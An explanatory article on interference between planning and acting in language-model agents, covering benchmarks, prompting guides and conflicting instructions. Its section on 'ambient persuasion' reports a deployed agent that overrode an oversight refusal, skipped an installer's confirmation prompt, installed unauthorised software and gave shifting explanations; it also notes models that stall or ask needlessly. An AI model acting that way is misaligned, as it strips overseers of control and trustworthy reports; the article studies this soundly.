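# Interference between deliberating and acting in a single language model agent

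## What it means for one agent to deliberate and act

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads its situation, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, sees the result, and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and handle office work. Most of these tasks require both deliberating and acting. Deliberating is working out what should happen, which includes noticing when nothing should happen yet. Acting is carrying out the steps without making mistakes or stalling. Usually one agent does both under one set of instructions, and many developers suspect that combining the two jobs makes it worse at each. They therefore split the work between a planner and an executor. The evidence that combining the jobs hurts performance is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from researchers testing different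 arrangements under the same name.

Suppose a company's booking software sends some evening customers a confirmation for the wrong day. An engineer asks an agent to fix the fault. The engineer also asks it to be careful throughout, because the software holds live reservations, and not to delay, because wrong confirmations go out every hour.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt, a list of text items with labels that set their priority. System messages have the highest priority, followed by messages from the developer, the user and the model. The engineer's two requests belong near the top of such a list, in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that come before any conversation. The model then generates either a message to the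 user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as a command to search the code for every line that handles dates. After a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again.

To fix the booking fault, the agent might search for the date code, open two files, write a small test that books a trip at 11 p.m., run it and see it fail, edit one line and run the test again, which takes about seven trips round the loop. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so the text grows, up to the limit of the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) a model can take in and produce in one call. When a session passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in. Codex lists its tool for updating a plan alongside its tool for running shell commands, so planning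 and acting are both steps in the same loop and add to the same text.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this mixture its best-known form, in which a model alternates short pieces of reasoning with single actions. In the paper's notation, an agent at step t has a context c_t, made up of all its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is everything that can be written in ordinary language. An item from L is called a thought, such as "The fault appears only after 10 p.m., so suspect the time-zone conversion." A thought doesn't change the outside world or produce an observation. It is only added to the context, so that c_(t+1) = (c_t, thought), where it can influence the next choice.

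Yao and colleagues compared reasoning alone, acting alone and the two combined, using a 2022 model. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best combined prompt succeeded in 71% of games and the best act-only prompt in 45%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, the combined prompt scored 27.4%, acting alone 25.7% and reasoning alone 29.4%. Adding reasoning to acting helped in both cases. Adding actions to reasoning slightly lowered the HotpotQA score, though it helped on a separate fact-checking test. In a sample of HotpotQA failures, Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of the combined prompt's failures to bad reasoning, against 16% for reasoning alone, and blamed the rigid alternation between thoughts and actions. This difference is weaker evidence of interference than it looks, because the bad-reasoning category includes getting stuck in a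 loop of repeated thoughts and actions, which a model that takes no actions can hardly do. The reasoning-only model also invented facts in 56% of its failures.

The gain from interleaving thoughts and actions has been questioned. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success in tasks such as ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resembled the test problem, and found no benefit from the interleaving itself. This is hard to reconcile with the original comparison, where both prompts used the same worked examples, one with thoughts and one without. At the least, it shows that the effect of something else in the prompt can easily be mistaken for an effect of combining the roles.

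### What each role must do well

In its deliberative role, an agent gathers information, weighs options, plans and decides whether to hold back. For the booking fault, this means finding the cause, choosing whether to correct how the software displays the date or how it stores it, and stopping to ask before making a repair that would rewrite existing reservations. In its executive role, the agent commits to a step, carries it out precisely and keeps going. Here that means editing the right line of the right file, giving each command valid arguments, and not abandoning the job after the first failed test.

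Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make a narrower distinction, in which planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out. Their experiment is a rare test of execution alone. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the knowledge needed. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Newer models get much further, but an agent can execute badly without any deliberation to distract it, so poor execution by an agent that does both is not enough to show that the two roles interfere.

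Deliberating and acting also need separate scores, because an agent can faithfully follow a useless plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores plan quality separately from plan adherence. Plan quality is whether the plan breaks the goal into a minimal set of workable steps, with the right tool for each, and plan adherence is whether the actions follow the plan. The paper also scores execution efficiency, which counts redundant steps regardless of the plan.

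In practice, deliberating and acting overlap more than these definitions suggest. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents on tasks much like the booking fault, with a four-phase plan in the system prompt: navigate to the likely cause, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. To reproduce a bug, an agent has to decide what would count as evidence and then run a test. Nothing in the loop forces the agent to follow the plan. Across 21,120 runs, agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so a bad result can come from a poor plan even when the execution was sound.

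### Three arrangements and what they share

Developers can arrange the deliberating and acting roles in three ways. In a combined prompt, one agent holds both roles at once under one set of instructions. With roles in turn, the engineer asks an agent for a plan and then, in the same conversation, tells it to carry the plan out. With separate contexts, a planner and an executor each see their own text and exchange messages. The arrangements differ in how much the roles share of the instructions, the context, and the weights, which are the numbers that training fixes inside the model.

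| Arrangement | Instructions | Context | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined prompt | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Roles in turn | Change with the role, though the old ones may stay in view | Shared | Shared |
| Separate contexts | Separate | Separate, apart from the messages | Shared if one model fills both roles |

The usual terms don't capture these differences. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call a system single-agent when all perception, planning and action happen in one sequential loop under one model instance. That definition covers both a model prompted to deliberate and act together and a model that takes the two roles in turn. The term "multi-agent" is no more precise. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, point out that the same structure, a coordinator with several workers, can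 describe a planner with its executors, a manager consulting specialists, or a monitor that keeps logs. Of these three, only the planner with its executors separates deliberation from action.

### The popular claim, taken apart

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a common argument for separating planning from acting. They argue that a single model that must both plan far ahead and carry out many small actions faces a heavy "cognitive load", and so decides badly or behaves inconsistently. This argument combines at least three claims. The first is that the combined agent does worse at each role than it would if it had only that role. The second is that dividing the roles improves results. The third is that division helps because it removes interference, rather than because the divided system also received more compute, a cleaner context or a better model.

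Evidence for the second claim is often mistaken for evidence for the last. *Plan-and-Act* is a good example. Its planner uses extra computation to write a new plan after every step, and its executor cleans the context by discarding redundant page text before the next action. Erdogan and colleagues also improved the models by training both parts on synthetic examples. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, division with off-the-shelf models raised success from 9.85% to 14.21%. The finished system reached 57.58% after the training, so most of the improvement cannot be credited to division alone.

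*TravelPlanner* (2024), a benchmark of trip-planning requests, compared agents that had to look up flights, hotels and restaurants before planning with agents that only had to plan. GPT-4-Turbo produced an acceptable plan in 0.6% of cases when it did both and 4.4% when it only planned. *TravelPlanner* suggested that agents, like people, have a limited "cognitive capacity" and get worse when multitasking. But the agents that only planned were given the information they needed, including destination cities taken from human plans. The other agents often failed to find it. For week-long trips, they noted an average of 0.8 flight searches, compared with 4 in the reference plans. An agent without flight information would plan badly even if planning were its only task.

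### A test for interference

Interference, then, is a loss in one role that comes from having to perform the other as well, with the model, the information and the compute held equal. Measuring it takes four conditions. For the booking fault they would look like this:

- **Plan-only.** The model receives the fault report, the relevant code and the test output, and writes a plan. It changes nothing.
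- **Act-only.** The model receives a finished plan and carries it out.
- **Combined.** One agent plans and acts under one prompt.
- **Divided.** A planner and an executor, both running on the same model, work in separate contexts.

Researchers then score plan quality and execution quality separately. The deliberative loss is the plan-quality score in the plan-only condition minus the plan-quality score in the combined condition. The executive loss is the execution-quality score in the act-only condition minus the execution-quality score in the combined condition.

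Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, ran a similar test with two simpler tasks, solving a problem and obeying a formatting rule. Adding one arithmetic problem cut DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with formatting rules from 89.3% to 78.5%. Adding a formatting rule cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on single arithmetic problems from 93.3% to 85.9%. Mittal also reports a fall from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule, so it mixes interference with a harder task. The same design can be used to study tool use, though Mittal tested only formatting, because it scores each task separately and checks for losses in both.

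A longer prompt can also hurt performance by itself. To control for this, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compares counting while carrying a second task with counting alongside the same amount of undemanding text. The undemanding text left the models' counting limit at 0.90 to 1.03 times its normal value, so length explained little there. When a model takes on roles in turn, the conversation history needs a similar control. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) compares a history about a different task with a history about the same task, rather than with an empty one, to isolate the effect of the switch.

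Success on the whole task cannot replace separate scores for the plan and its execution. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had a model score plans from 0 to 3. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 when a ReAct loop carried them out, and 48% of the tasks succeeded. When the system tried several candidate plans and kept the best run, the plans averaged 2.53 and 91% of the tasks succeeded. The correlation between a plan's score and the outcome never exceeded 0.181. The mismatch is partly due to the scoring, since scores bunched near the top of a scale can't predict much, and partly due to the extra compute that several attempts use. The design distinguishes a bad plan from bad execution, but it cannot measure interference because no condition has the model execute a plan it did not have to write.

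### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a team runs the test on 100 software faults with two models. All the figures below are invented. Plan quality is the percentage of plans that an expert would approve, and execution quality is the percentage of plan steps that the agent carries out correctly. The act-only agent receives the combined agent's plans, to keep the execution scores fair. Each role alone has 20,000 tokens, so the fair budget for an agent or a pair that does both is 40,000.

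| Condition | Tokens per fault | Model A: plan | Model A: execution | Model B: plan | Model B: execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-only | 20,000 | 80 | – | 71 | – |
| Act-only | 20,000 | – | 90 | – | 81 |
| Combined | 40,000 | 62 | 74 | 70 | 80 |
| Divided | 40,000 | 78 | 88 | 70 | 79 |
| Combined | 80,000 | 63 | 75 | 80 | 90 |
| Divided | 80,000 | 79 | 89 | 80 | 90 |

It would be careless to compare the combined agent at 40,000 tokens with the divided pair at 80,000, even though two agents naturally use more, because the comparison mixes the effect of division with that of a larger budget. Division would then seem to improve both models' scores, by 17 and 15 points for model A and by 10 and 10 for model B. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier comparisons, which let prompts, tools and budgets vary along with the architecture.

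The other rows distinguish the two cases. Model A loses 18 points of plan quality (80 − 62) and 16 points of execution quality (90 − 74) when it does both jobs. Dividing the jobs at the same budget recovers 16 and 14 of those points, while doubling the combined agent's budget recovers only one of each, so Model A's loss is interference. Model B loses one point in each role, which is probably noise with 100 faults. Its combined agent matches the divided pair when it can spend as many tokens, so it only needed a larger budget.

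The test can't detect whether training a model to use tools has made it a worse planner, because all four conditions use the same weights. Any such loss also affects the plan-only condition, so it cancels out in the subtraction. Detecting it requires comparing models with different training, for instance with a log-odds measure of how reasoning and tool use interact.

The four conditions also don't show what went wrong in model A, because using separate contexts splits both the instructions and the context. Giving the model the two roles in turn can help identify the cause. If model A recovers when the engineer asks it, in the same conversation, to plan carefully first and then act promptly, the cause was probably holding both instructions at once. If it stays near 62 and 74, the shared context is the more likely cause.

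## Instructions to be cautious and decisive in the same prompt

The engineer with the booking fault asked the agent both to be careful and not to delay. For most of the job, these instructions don't conflict. Searching the code for lines that handle dates, for example, is both safe and quick. They conflict only if the agent finds that the best repair would rewrite reservations already in the database. To be careful, it should then stop and ask the engineer, but the engineer may not answer until morning, and waiting would go against the instruction not to delay.

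### What a model can do with two opposed instructions

The agent loop does not determine which instruction the model follows. Both are in the system prompt at every step, so neither has priority over the other.

The model may follow one instruction and ignore the other. It may instead spend reasoning on reconciling them, for example by looking for a repair that leaves stored reservations alone. The engineer would probably welcome that, although it uses tokens and such a repair may not exist. Or the model may follow whichever instruction the latest text makes more salient. A log full of customer complaints could make it favour speed, and a code comment about reservations lost in an earlier repair could make it favour caution. The same agent with the same prompt could then be rash on one fault and timid on the next, which makes the problem hard to find by testing.

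### What OpenAI tells developers

In August 2025, OpenAI described the problem in its prompting guide for GPT-5. The guide uses "eagerness" for the balance between acting on initiative and waiting for guidance, and contains sample prompts for lowering and raising it. The prompt for less eagerness tells the model to gather just enough context and to stop searching as soon as it can act. A stricter version allows at most two tool calls and accepts an answer that may not be fully correct. The prompt for more eagerness tells the model to keep going until it has solved the problem, never to hand the task back when it is uncertain, and not to ask the user to confirm assumptions.

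Caution can mean researching for longer or asking the user sooner, and each prompt encourages only one of these. The strict low-eagerness prompt cuts research short but tells the model to go back to the user if it needs more time. The high-eagerness prompt allows plenty of research but forbids questions. An engineer who writes "be careful" has not told the agent which kind of caution to use.

OpenAI warned that contradictory instructions could harm GPT-5 more than other models, because GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them instead of picking one at random. Its example is a prompt for an assistant that schedules patients. One line forbids booking an appointment without consent recorded in the patient's chart, but a later line tells the assistant to give urgent cases the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient first. The prompt also tells the assistant to look up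 the patient's profile before doing anything else, but to direct the patient to call 911 immediately in an emergency. Each instruction looks reasonable by itself, and they conflict only when a patient is seriously ill.

OpenAI fixed the emergency rule by adding an exception to skip the lookup in an emergency. This works because it specifies which rule to set aside and when. The other fix has the assistant assign the slot after informing the patient. But a patient can be informed without having given recorded consent, so the revised prompt still contains two conflicting rules. Such contradictions are evidently hard to remove, even for people looking for them.

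The guide also reports that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had used a prompt urging the agent to be thorough and to get the full picture before replying. This helped older models, which needed the prompting. GPT-5 already gathered context readily, and on small tasks the same wording often made it search repeatedly for things it already knew. Cursor softened the wording, and the needless searching decreased. Some of that searching may have been ordinary overthinking, which models also show when their instructions don't conflict.

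Cursor also had the opposite problem, because GPT-5 sometimes stopped to ask before taking the next step of a long task. Cursor's developers added an explanation that users see each edit as a proposal they can reject, so the agent could act boldly. Instead of rewording a rule, this fix gives the agent a fact that removes the conflict, since an edit the user can reject is both decisive and safe.

These are a developer's observations. OpenAI published no measurements of the harm from contradictions or of Cursor's changes, although the guide includes a benchmark figure on preserving a model's reasoning between calls. OpenAI apparently did not consider mixing persistence with caution harmful in itself, since its own test prompts do so. One, for a shop's customer-service agent, tells the model to keep going until it has resolved the query, but to get an explicit "yes" before changing an order.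 Another, for command-line tasks, tells the model not to stop when it is uncertain and not to guess about files. An agent can follow both of those rules by looking up the answer, if it is available.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) contains an example closer to the booking fault. The prompt for an event-planning agent tells it to make sensible assumptions about missing details such as budget and headcount, and to ask for clarification only when safety or correctness requires it. The next paragraph tells it to pause and ask if the date, city or headcount is missing. In testing, the agent sometimes wrote dense essays and sometimes refused to propose any plan without asking more questions. OpenAI's remedy is to show the model the prompt and a batch of failures, ask which lines caused them, and then ask separately for small edits. The sample edits cover only length and format, not the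 contradiction about when to ask. The prompt also contained conflicting rules about length, tone and tool use, so the example cannot show which conflict made the agent hesitate.

Later guides replace blanket rules with conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to keep words such as "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, and to use decision rules for judgement calls such as when to search or ask. In one sample prompt, the model is to use as few rounds of tool use as possible, but to put correctness above speed. In another, it may ask a question only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create a meaningful risk.

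OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a different main complaint. GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often than earlier models, which would have made assumptions, and it sometimes stops when the user expected it to continue. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file, which holds instructions for a particular kind of task, can also make it pause early. OpenAI's sample prompts therefore encourage action. They tell the model that reversible steps need no permission, and that it should finish all the preparation first so that the user's approval is the last step. OpenAI gives no measurements for this advice either. If the advice is right, the engineer's two instructions might have made GPT-5 search needlessly and could make GPT-6 Astra stall, so a prompt that balances caution and decisiveness in one model needs testing again on the next.

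### Experiments on conflicting instructions

Controlled experiments give firmer evidence about which instruction a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as instructions to name the fields in a data file in different styles. They kept the wording fixed and varied whether it appeared in the system prompt, a user's message, a tool result or a note saved from an earlier session. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights, most both with and without intermediate reasoning, and used a program to score 1,887,356 replies.

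When two conflicting instructions appeared in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share was 23% to 63%. If instructions about caution and speed behave the same way, the order of two sentences in the engineer's system prompt could determine whether the agent asks before it rewrites the reservations.

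Models often followed later text instead of standing instructions. When a line in the system prompt conflicted with a later message, Alibaba's Qwen 3 models followed the line in only 6% to 17% of cases, and the newer Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. OpenAI had trained its two gpt-oss models to rank system prompt instructions above the user's, and they followed the line in 63% and 76% of cases. The system prompt worked especially poorly for rules about action. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the rule less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when it was in the system prompt than when the same words, labelled as the operator's policy, opened a user message. Part of this gap may come from the tool descriptions, which also sit in the system prompt, next to the rule.

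When the models chose between two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9% of their replies flagged the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword count. An engineer reading the agent's final message would seldom learn that it had dropped one of the instructions.

Most of these conflicts were arbitrary, so neither option was wiser than the other. The 120 scenarios about whether to refuse an action that needs permission are the closest to the engineer's problem. Laddha and colleagues also deliberately made the instructions incompatible, whereas an agent can usually be both careful and quick. They measured which instruction a model followed, not whether having both made it plan or act worse.

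Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, used conflicts much more like the engineer's. They studied systems of several agents and had a language model write matched pairs of inputs, one with a conflict and one without. In one type of conflict, the system message requires the agent to ask clarifying questions when a request is vague, while the user's message forbids questions and demands an answer based on an assumption. Another type sets expert reasoning against a superficial answer, and a third sets finding the root cause against a quick fix. These three types make up half of the 100 pairs the researchers requested from the model.

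They report that agents kept to their roles less well when the two messages conflicted, though their general ability stayed about the same. They then compared the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next, with and without a conflict. The largest changes were concentrated in the middle layers. Training only those layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its accuracy on medical questions from 29.2% to 34.8% in one multi-agent framework, while training randomly chosen layers raised it to 31.3%.

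So how well a model handles conflicting instructions may be partly separate from its general ability, and developers may be able to improve it. But the paired inputs differed in wording as well as in whether they conflicted, and the wording could account for some of the change in attention. Wan and colleagues give no separate result for conflicts between asking and assuming. Their training also taught the model to follow the system message when instructions conflict, which would not help the engineer, because both of the engineer's instructions are in the system message.

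### The same guidance in a different place

The position of guidance in a prompt can also change how an agent works, even when the guidance contains no deliberate contradiction. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (*SCOPE*, 2025) built a system that reviews an agent's work as it goes and adds short guidelines to its prompt, such as trying synonyms when a search fails. They tested the guidelines in several positions on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and tool use.

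| Place of the guidelines | Tasks solved | Accuracy | Errors | Step-limit hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 54 | 32.7% | 1,714 | 255 |
| System prompt | 76 | 46.1% | 1,461 | 227 |
| User prompt | 68 | 41.2% | 1,000 | 130 |
| General ones in system prompt, task-specific ones in user prompt | 59 | 35.8% | 1,204 | 141 |
| Saved ones in system prompt, new ones in user prompt | 72 | 43.6% | 1,109 | 139 |

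Guidelines helped in both the system prompt and the user prompt, but moving them from the system prompt to the user prompt cut errors by almost a third and lowered accuracy. Pei and colleagues suggest that the agent treated guidelines in the system prompt as background and kept exploring, but followed those in the user prompt too strictly and gave up early. If so, the same advice made the agent bolder or more cautious depending on where it appeared. This is a hypothesis, and the accuracy gap is only eight tasks, which could be chance. The guidelines also differed somewhat between conditions, because the system wrote them while the agent worked.

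The paper's explanation for why splitting general and task-specific guidelines worked poorly is weaker. Pei and colleagues argue that guidance in two places gave the agent conflicting priorities and made it overcautious, but the arrangement in the last row also used both places and solved 13 more tasks than the split. They also cite the split's low error count as a sign of overcaution, but two other arrangements had fewer errors.

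In another experiment, Pei and colleagues developed one set of guidelines for efficiency and another for thoroughness, and gave each to a separate run of the agent. When a website blocked access, the efficient version learned to pass the job quickly to another agent, and the thorough version learned to look for an archived copy. The efficient version solved 74 tasks and the thorough one 76. Only 56 of these were the same tasks, so together they solved 94. Speed and care seem to suit partly different tasks, although any two runs of an agent will differ somewhat. No agent received both sets of guidelines, so the experiment can't show whether a combined prompt would lose either advantage.

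### An agent told to ask first and to be resourceful

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes what happened when an agent with conflicting instructions had wide access to a real computer. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations for a research lab at the University of Cincinnati. Its guidelines required it to ask first about anything it was uncertain of, but also to be resourceful and try to work things out before asking. Nothing established which guideline took priority.

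The head of the lab asked the agent and an oversight agent to evaluate a software tool. The first agent recommended installing it immediately. The oversight agent objected that nobody had checked the tool's security or shown a need for it, and the head of the lab agreed to wait. The oversight agent then messaged the first agent to stand down, and the first agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The agent pointed out a real configuration problem and presented the tool as the solution. The head of the lab replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent said it was proceeding with approval and began the installation in the same turn.

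The installer prompted for confirmation, so the agent reran it in a way that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the list of the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed another package system-wide, tried to set up access to an online service, and attempted an operation that required administrator rights, which the operating system refused. Twelve minutes after the exchange began, the head of the lab noticed and told the agent to stop, which it did. The oversight agent found and removed the system-wide package the next day, but only a fuller review days later revealed the 107 components and the overwritten list.

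Cuadros and Maiga interpret this as an error in weighing instructions: the forwarded thread made the general advice to be resourceful more salient than the specific refusal. This fits the order of events, but so do simpler explanations. The agent had favoured the tool from the start, and it had unrestricted access to the command line. The rule about asking first covered emails, public posts and anything that leaves the machine, but not software installation, so a confident agent might have installed software without breaking it. The agent's clearest breach was acting against the oversight agent's refusal.

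The agent's own explanations don't settle the matter. It first reported a technical failure caused by a missing component, but in a later interview its explanation was that the benefits were so great that they cancelled the refusal. A single case also can't show how often such failures happen. Because nobody reran the events without the thread or without the advice to be resourceful, we can't tell whether either changed the agent's behavior. Cuadros, who built and operated the system, also took part in the incident, though the timeline rests mainly on system logs.

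### Ranking, thresholds and enforced refusals

The simplest remedy is to state which instruction takes priority, and when. The engineer could write, "Work quickly, but never change a stored reservation without my approval." OpenAI similarly recommends telling GPT-6 models whether the user's instructions outrank those in a skill file.

Laddha and colleagues tested how well models obey such rankings by attaching a priority number to each instruction. Intermediate reasoning helped the larger models. Among replies that chose an option, Qwen3.5-122B obeyed the ranking 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. But even with only two ranks, every model scored below 95% when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures. Stating a priority is well worth doing, but models still fail too often to rely on it for actions that can't be undone.

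A developer can also set a separate threshold for each tool, specifying how uncertain the agent must be before it asks the user. In its GPT-5 guide, OpenAI gives the example of a shopping agent, which should ask at a much lower level of uncertainty before it pays than before it searches. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and D the loss from stopping to ask. If asking would prevent the mistake, it is worthwhile when pL > D, or p > D/L. The threshold is lower for paying because a wrong payment has a larger L than a wrong search.

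Suppose that waiting for the engineer is as bad as 20 wrong confirmations, a misdirected code search is less bad than one, and a bad rewrite of the reservations is as bad as 2,000. For the search, D/L is above 1, so the agent should never ask first. For the rewrite, D/L is 0.01, so the agent should ask if there is more than a 1% chance that the rewrite is wrong. With thresholds like these, the engineer doesn't have to choose between caution and speed for every action at once.

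The weakness of this rule is that the agent has to estimate p itself. The agent in Cincinnati acted as though it had approval, and a threshold written in its prompt might not have stopped it. Cuadros and Maiga therefore recommend that software outside the model store and enforce each refusal, instead of leaving it only in the context. They also recommend new authorisation whenever an agent moves to a higher level of access, and confirmation steps that require an approval code from outside the agent.

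The incident supports that last recommendation, because the agent could skip the installer's question but could not override the operating system's refusal. For the booking fault, the engineer could give the agent a database account that can read reservations but not change them. The agent could then find the cause, prepare the repair and test it on a copy without stopping to ask. Only the rewrite would have to wait for the engineer, and some customers might receive wrong confirmations in the meantime.

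## Thinking too long or acting too soon

Even an agent that cannot change the reservations must decide at every step whether it knows enough to act. Before it edits the date code, it can reason about what the edit would do or try it in a test copy. Reasoning uses tokens without bringing in new facts, while acting brings in facts but takes time, fills the context and sometimes does damage. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, called this choice the reasoning-action dilemma.

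An agent that plans without ever acting, or acts without a plan, may be misjudging when to stop thinking, which can look like interference between deliberating and acting. If so, a better stopping rule would fix the problem without adding a second agent.

### When another check pays

The earlier threshold for asking the engineer, p > D/L, assumed that asking would prevent the mistake. Decision theorists worked out a more general rule in the 1960s, called the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that can ask a user questions. The rule works equally well for deciding whether to run a test or reason for another round.

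Let b stand for the agent's beliefs, meaning the probability it gives to each possible state of affairs, and let V(b) be the expected value of the best action given those beliefs. A check has several possible results y, each with probability p(y), and each would change the beliefs to b_y. Then

VoI = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over all the possible results. The check pays if VoI is greater than its cost.

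Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent sees a 70% chance that the time-zone conversion causes the wrong dates and a 30% chance that the way the database stores them does. The right repair earns 100 points and the wrong one earns none, so repairing the conversion now earns 70 points on average. Running a test deducts 5 points and identifies the true cause 90% of the time.

The test will indicate the conversion with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the agent can then be 95.5% sure of it (0.63/0.66). It will indicate storage with probability 0.34, and the agent can then be 79.4% sure of that (0.27/0.34). The expected value after the test is 0.66 × 95.5 + 0.34 × 79.4 = 90, so the test adds 20 points, from which 5 are deducted for running it.

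| Check | Value of acting now | Value after the check | VoI | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning, right 75% of the time | 70 | 75 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A test, right 90% of the time | 70 | 90 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| A second test, if the first pointed to the conversion | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| A second test, if the first pointed to storage | 79.4 | 90 | 10.6 | 5 | 5.6 |

A check has value only if some result would change what the agent does. The third row is zero because even a contradictory second result would only bring the agent back to 70%, and it would still repair the conversion.

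But if the agent wrongly believes its reasoning is right 90% of the time, it expects to gain 18 points from reasoning and only 15 from the test, so it reasons when it should test. If it starts out 95% sure that the conversion is at fault when the evidence supports only 70%, the test seems useless, and the agent repairs the conversion at once. So bad estimates alone can make the same agent think too long about one fault and act too soon on another.

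Dong and colleagues had the language model itself supply the probabilities and looked only one question ahead. Across guessing games, diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

### The 2025 overthinking study

Cuadron and colleagues defined overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, rather than by the length of the reasoning. They studied 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with tests that check each repair. Every model worked as a single agent in the same framework.

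Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the record of each run and scored it from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 3 meant the agent consistently waited for feedback, and 8 to 10 meant it relied entirely on its own reasoning. Claude did not see whether the repair had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. The paper gives the total number of runs as 4,018 in some places and 3,908 in others.

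The failures took three forms. In "analysis paralysis", the agent writes longer and longer plans but carries out little of them. In "rogue actions", it meets an error and then issues several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first worked. In "premature disengagement", it predicts that its repair works, or that no repair will, and ends the task without checking. Only the first is thinking too long in the ordinary sense. In the other two, the agent commits itself without evidence, which the engineer would probably call acting too soon.

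Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others. Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others. However, these comparisons are between different models, and a model's weakness may cause both its overthinking and its failures. In the two model families that Cuadron and colleagues tested at several sizes, smaller models tended to have higher scores.

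Comparisons within one model are more informative. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the bugs at low reasoning effort and 29.1% at high effort, while its average overthinking score fell slightly, from 2.77 to 2.43. (The paper reports this as a 35% difference, but its averages differ by 14%.) When the researchers let high-effort o1 call tools in its native format, success rose to 47.7% and the score fell to 1.05. Changing the tool-call format shouldn't make an agent better at judging when to stop thinking, so the score probably also reflects difficulty issuing actions.

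Cuadron and colleagues then used the score to choose between runs. They ran low-effort o1 twice on each bug and kept the run with the lower score, which raised success from 21.0% to 27.3%. The two runs cost $800, 43% less than the $1,400 for one high-effort run. With three runs, success reached 30.3% for $1,200. All the runs used the same model, so differences in ability between models can't explain the gain. But the judge reads the whole run and penalises agents that quit early, so its score may partly reflect whether the run failed. The costs also leave out the judge's fees.

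*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) also tested models that are now outdated, and whether thinking helped them depended on the kind of task. Without the thoughts in a ReAct loop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success at web shopping rose from 71% to 87%, while its success at simulated household chores fell from 95% to 84%. Each test had 55 tasks, so the differences amount to nine tasks and six.

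### What more effort buys in 2026

Most current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied this setting for eight models while keeping the tasks, prompts and agent framework the same. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Some of these changes are luck, since each agent tried each task only once. When the researchers repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

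The effect on cost was much clearer. On coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, more effort raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 and the number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4. Turning reasoning off could be expensive too. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls on easy tasks, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much because it reread a growing context at each call. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) likewise found that low effort did not reliably save tokens per solved task, and that higher effort raised completion rates for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.

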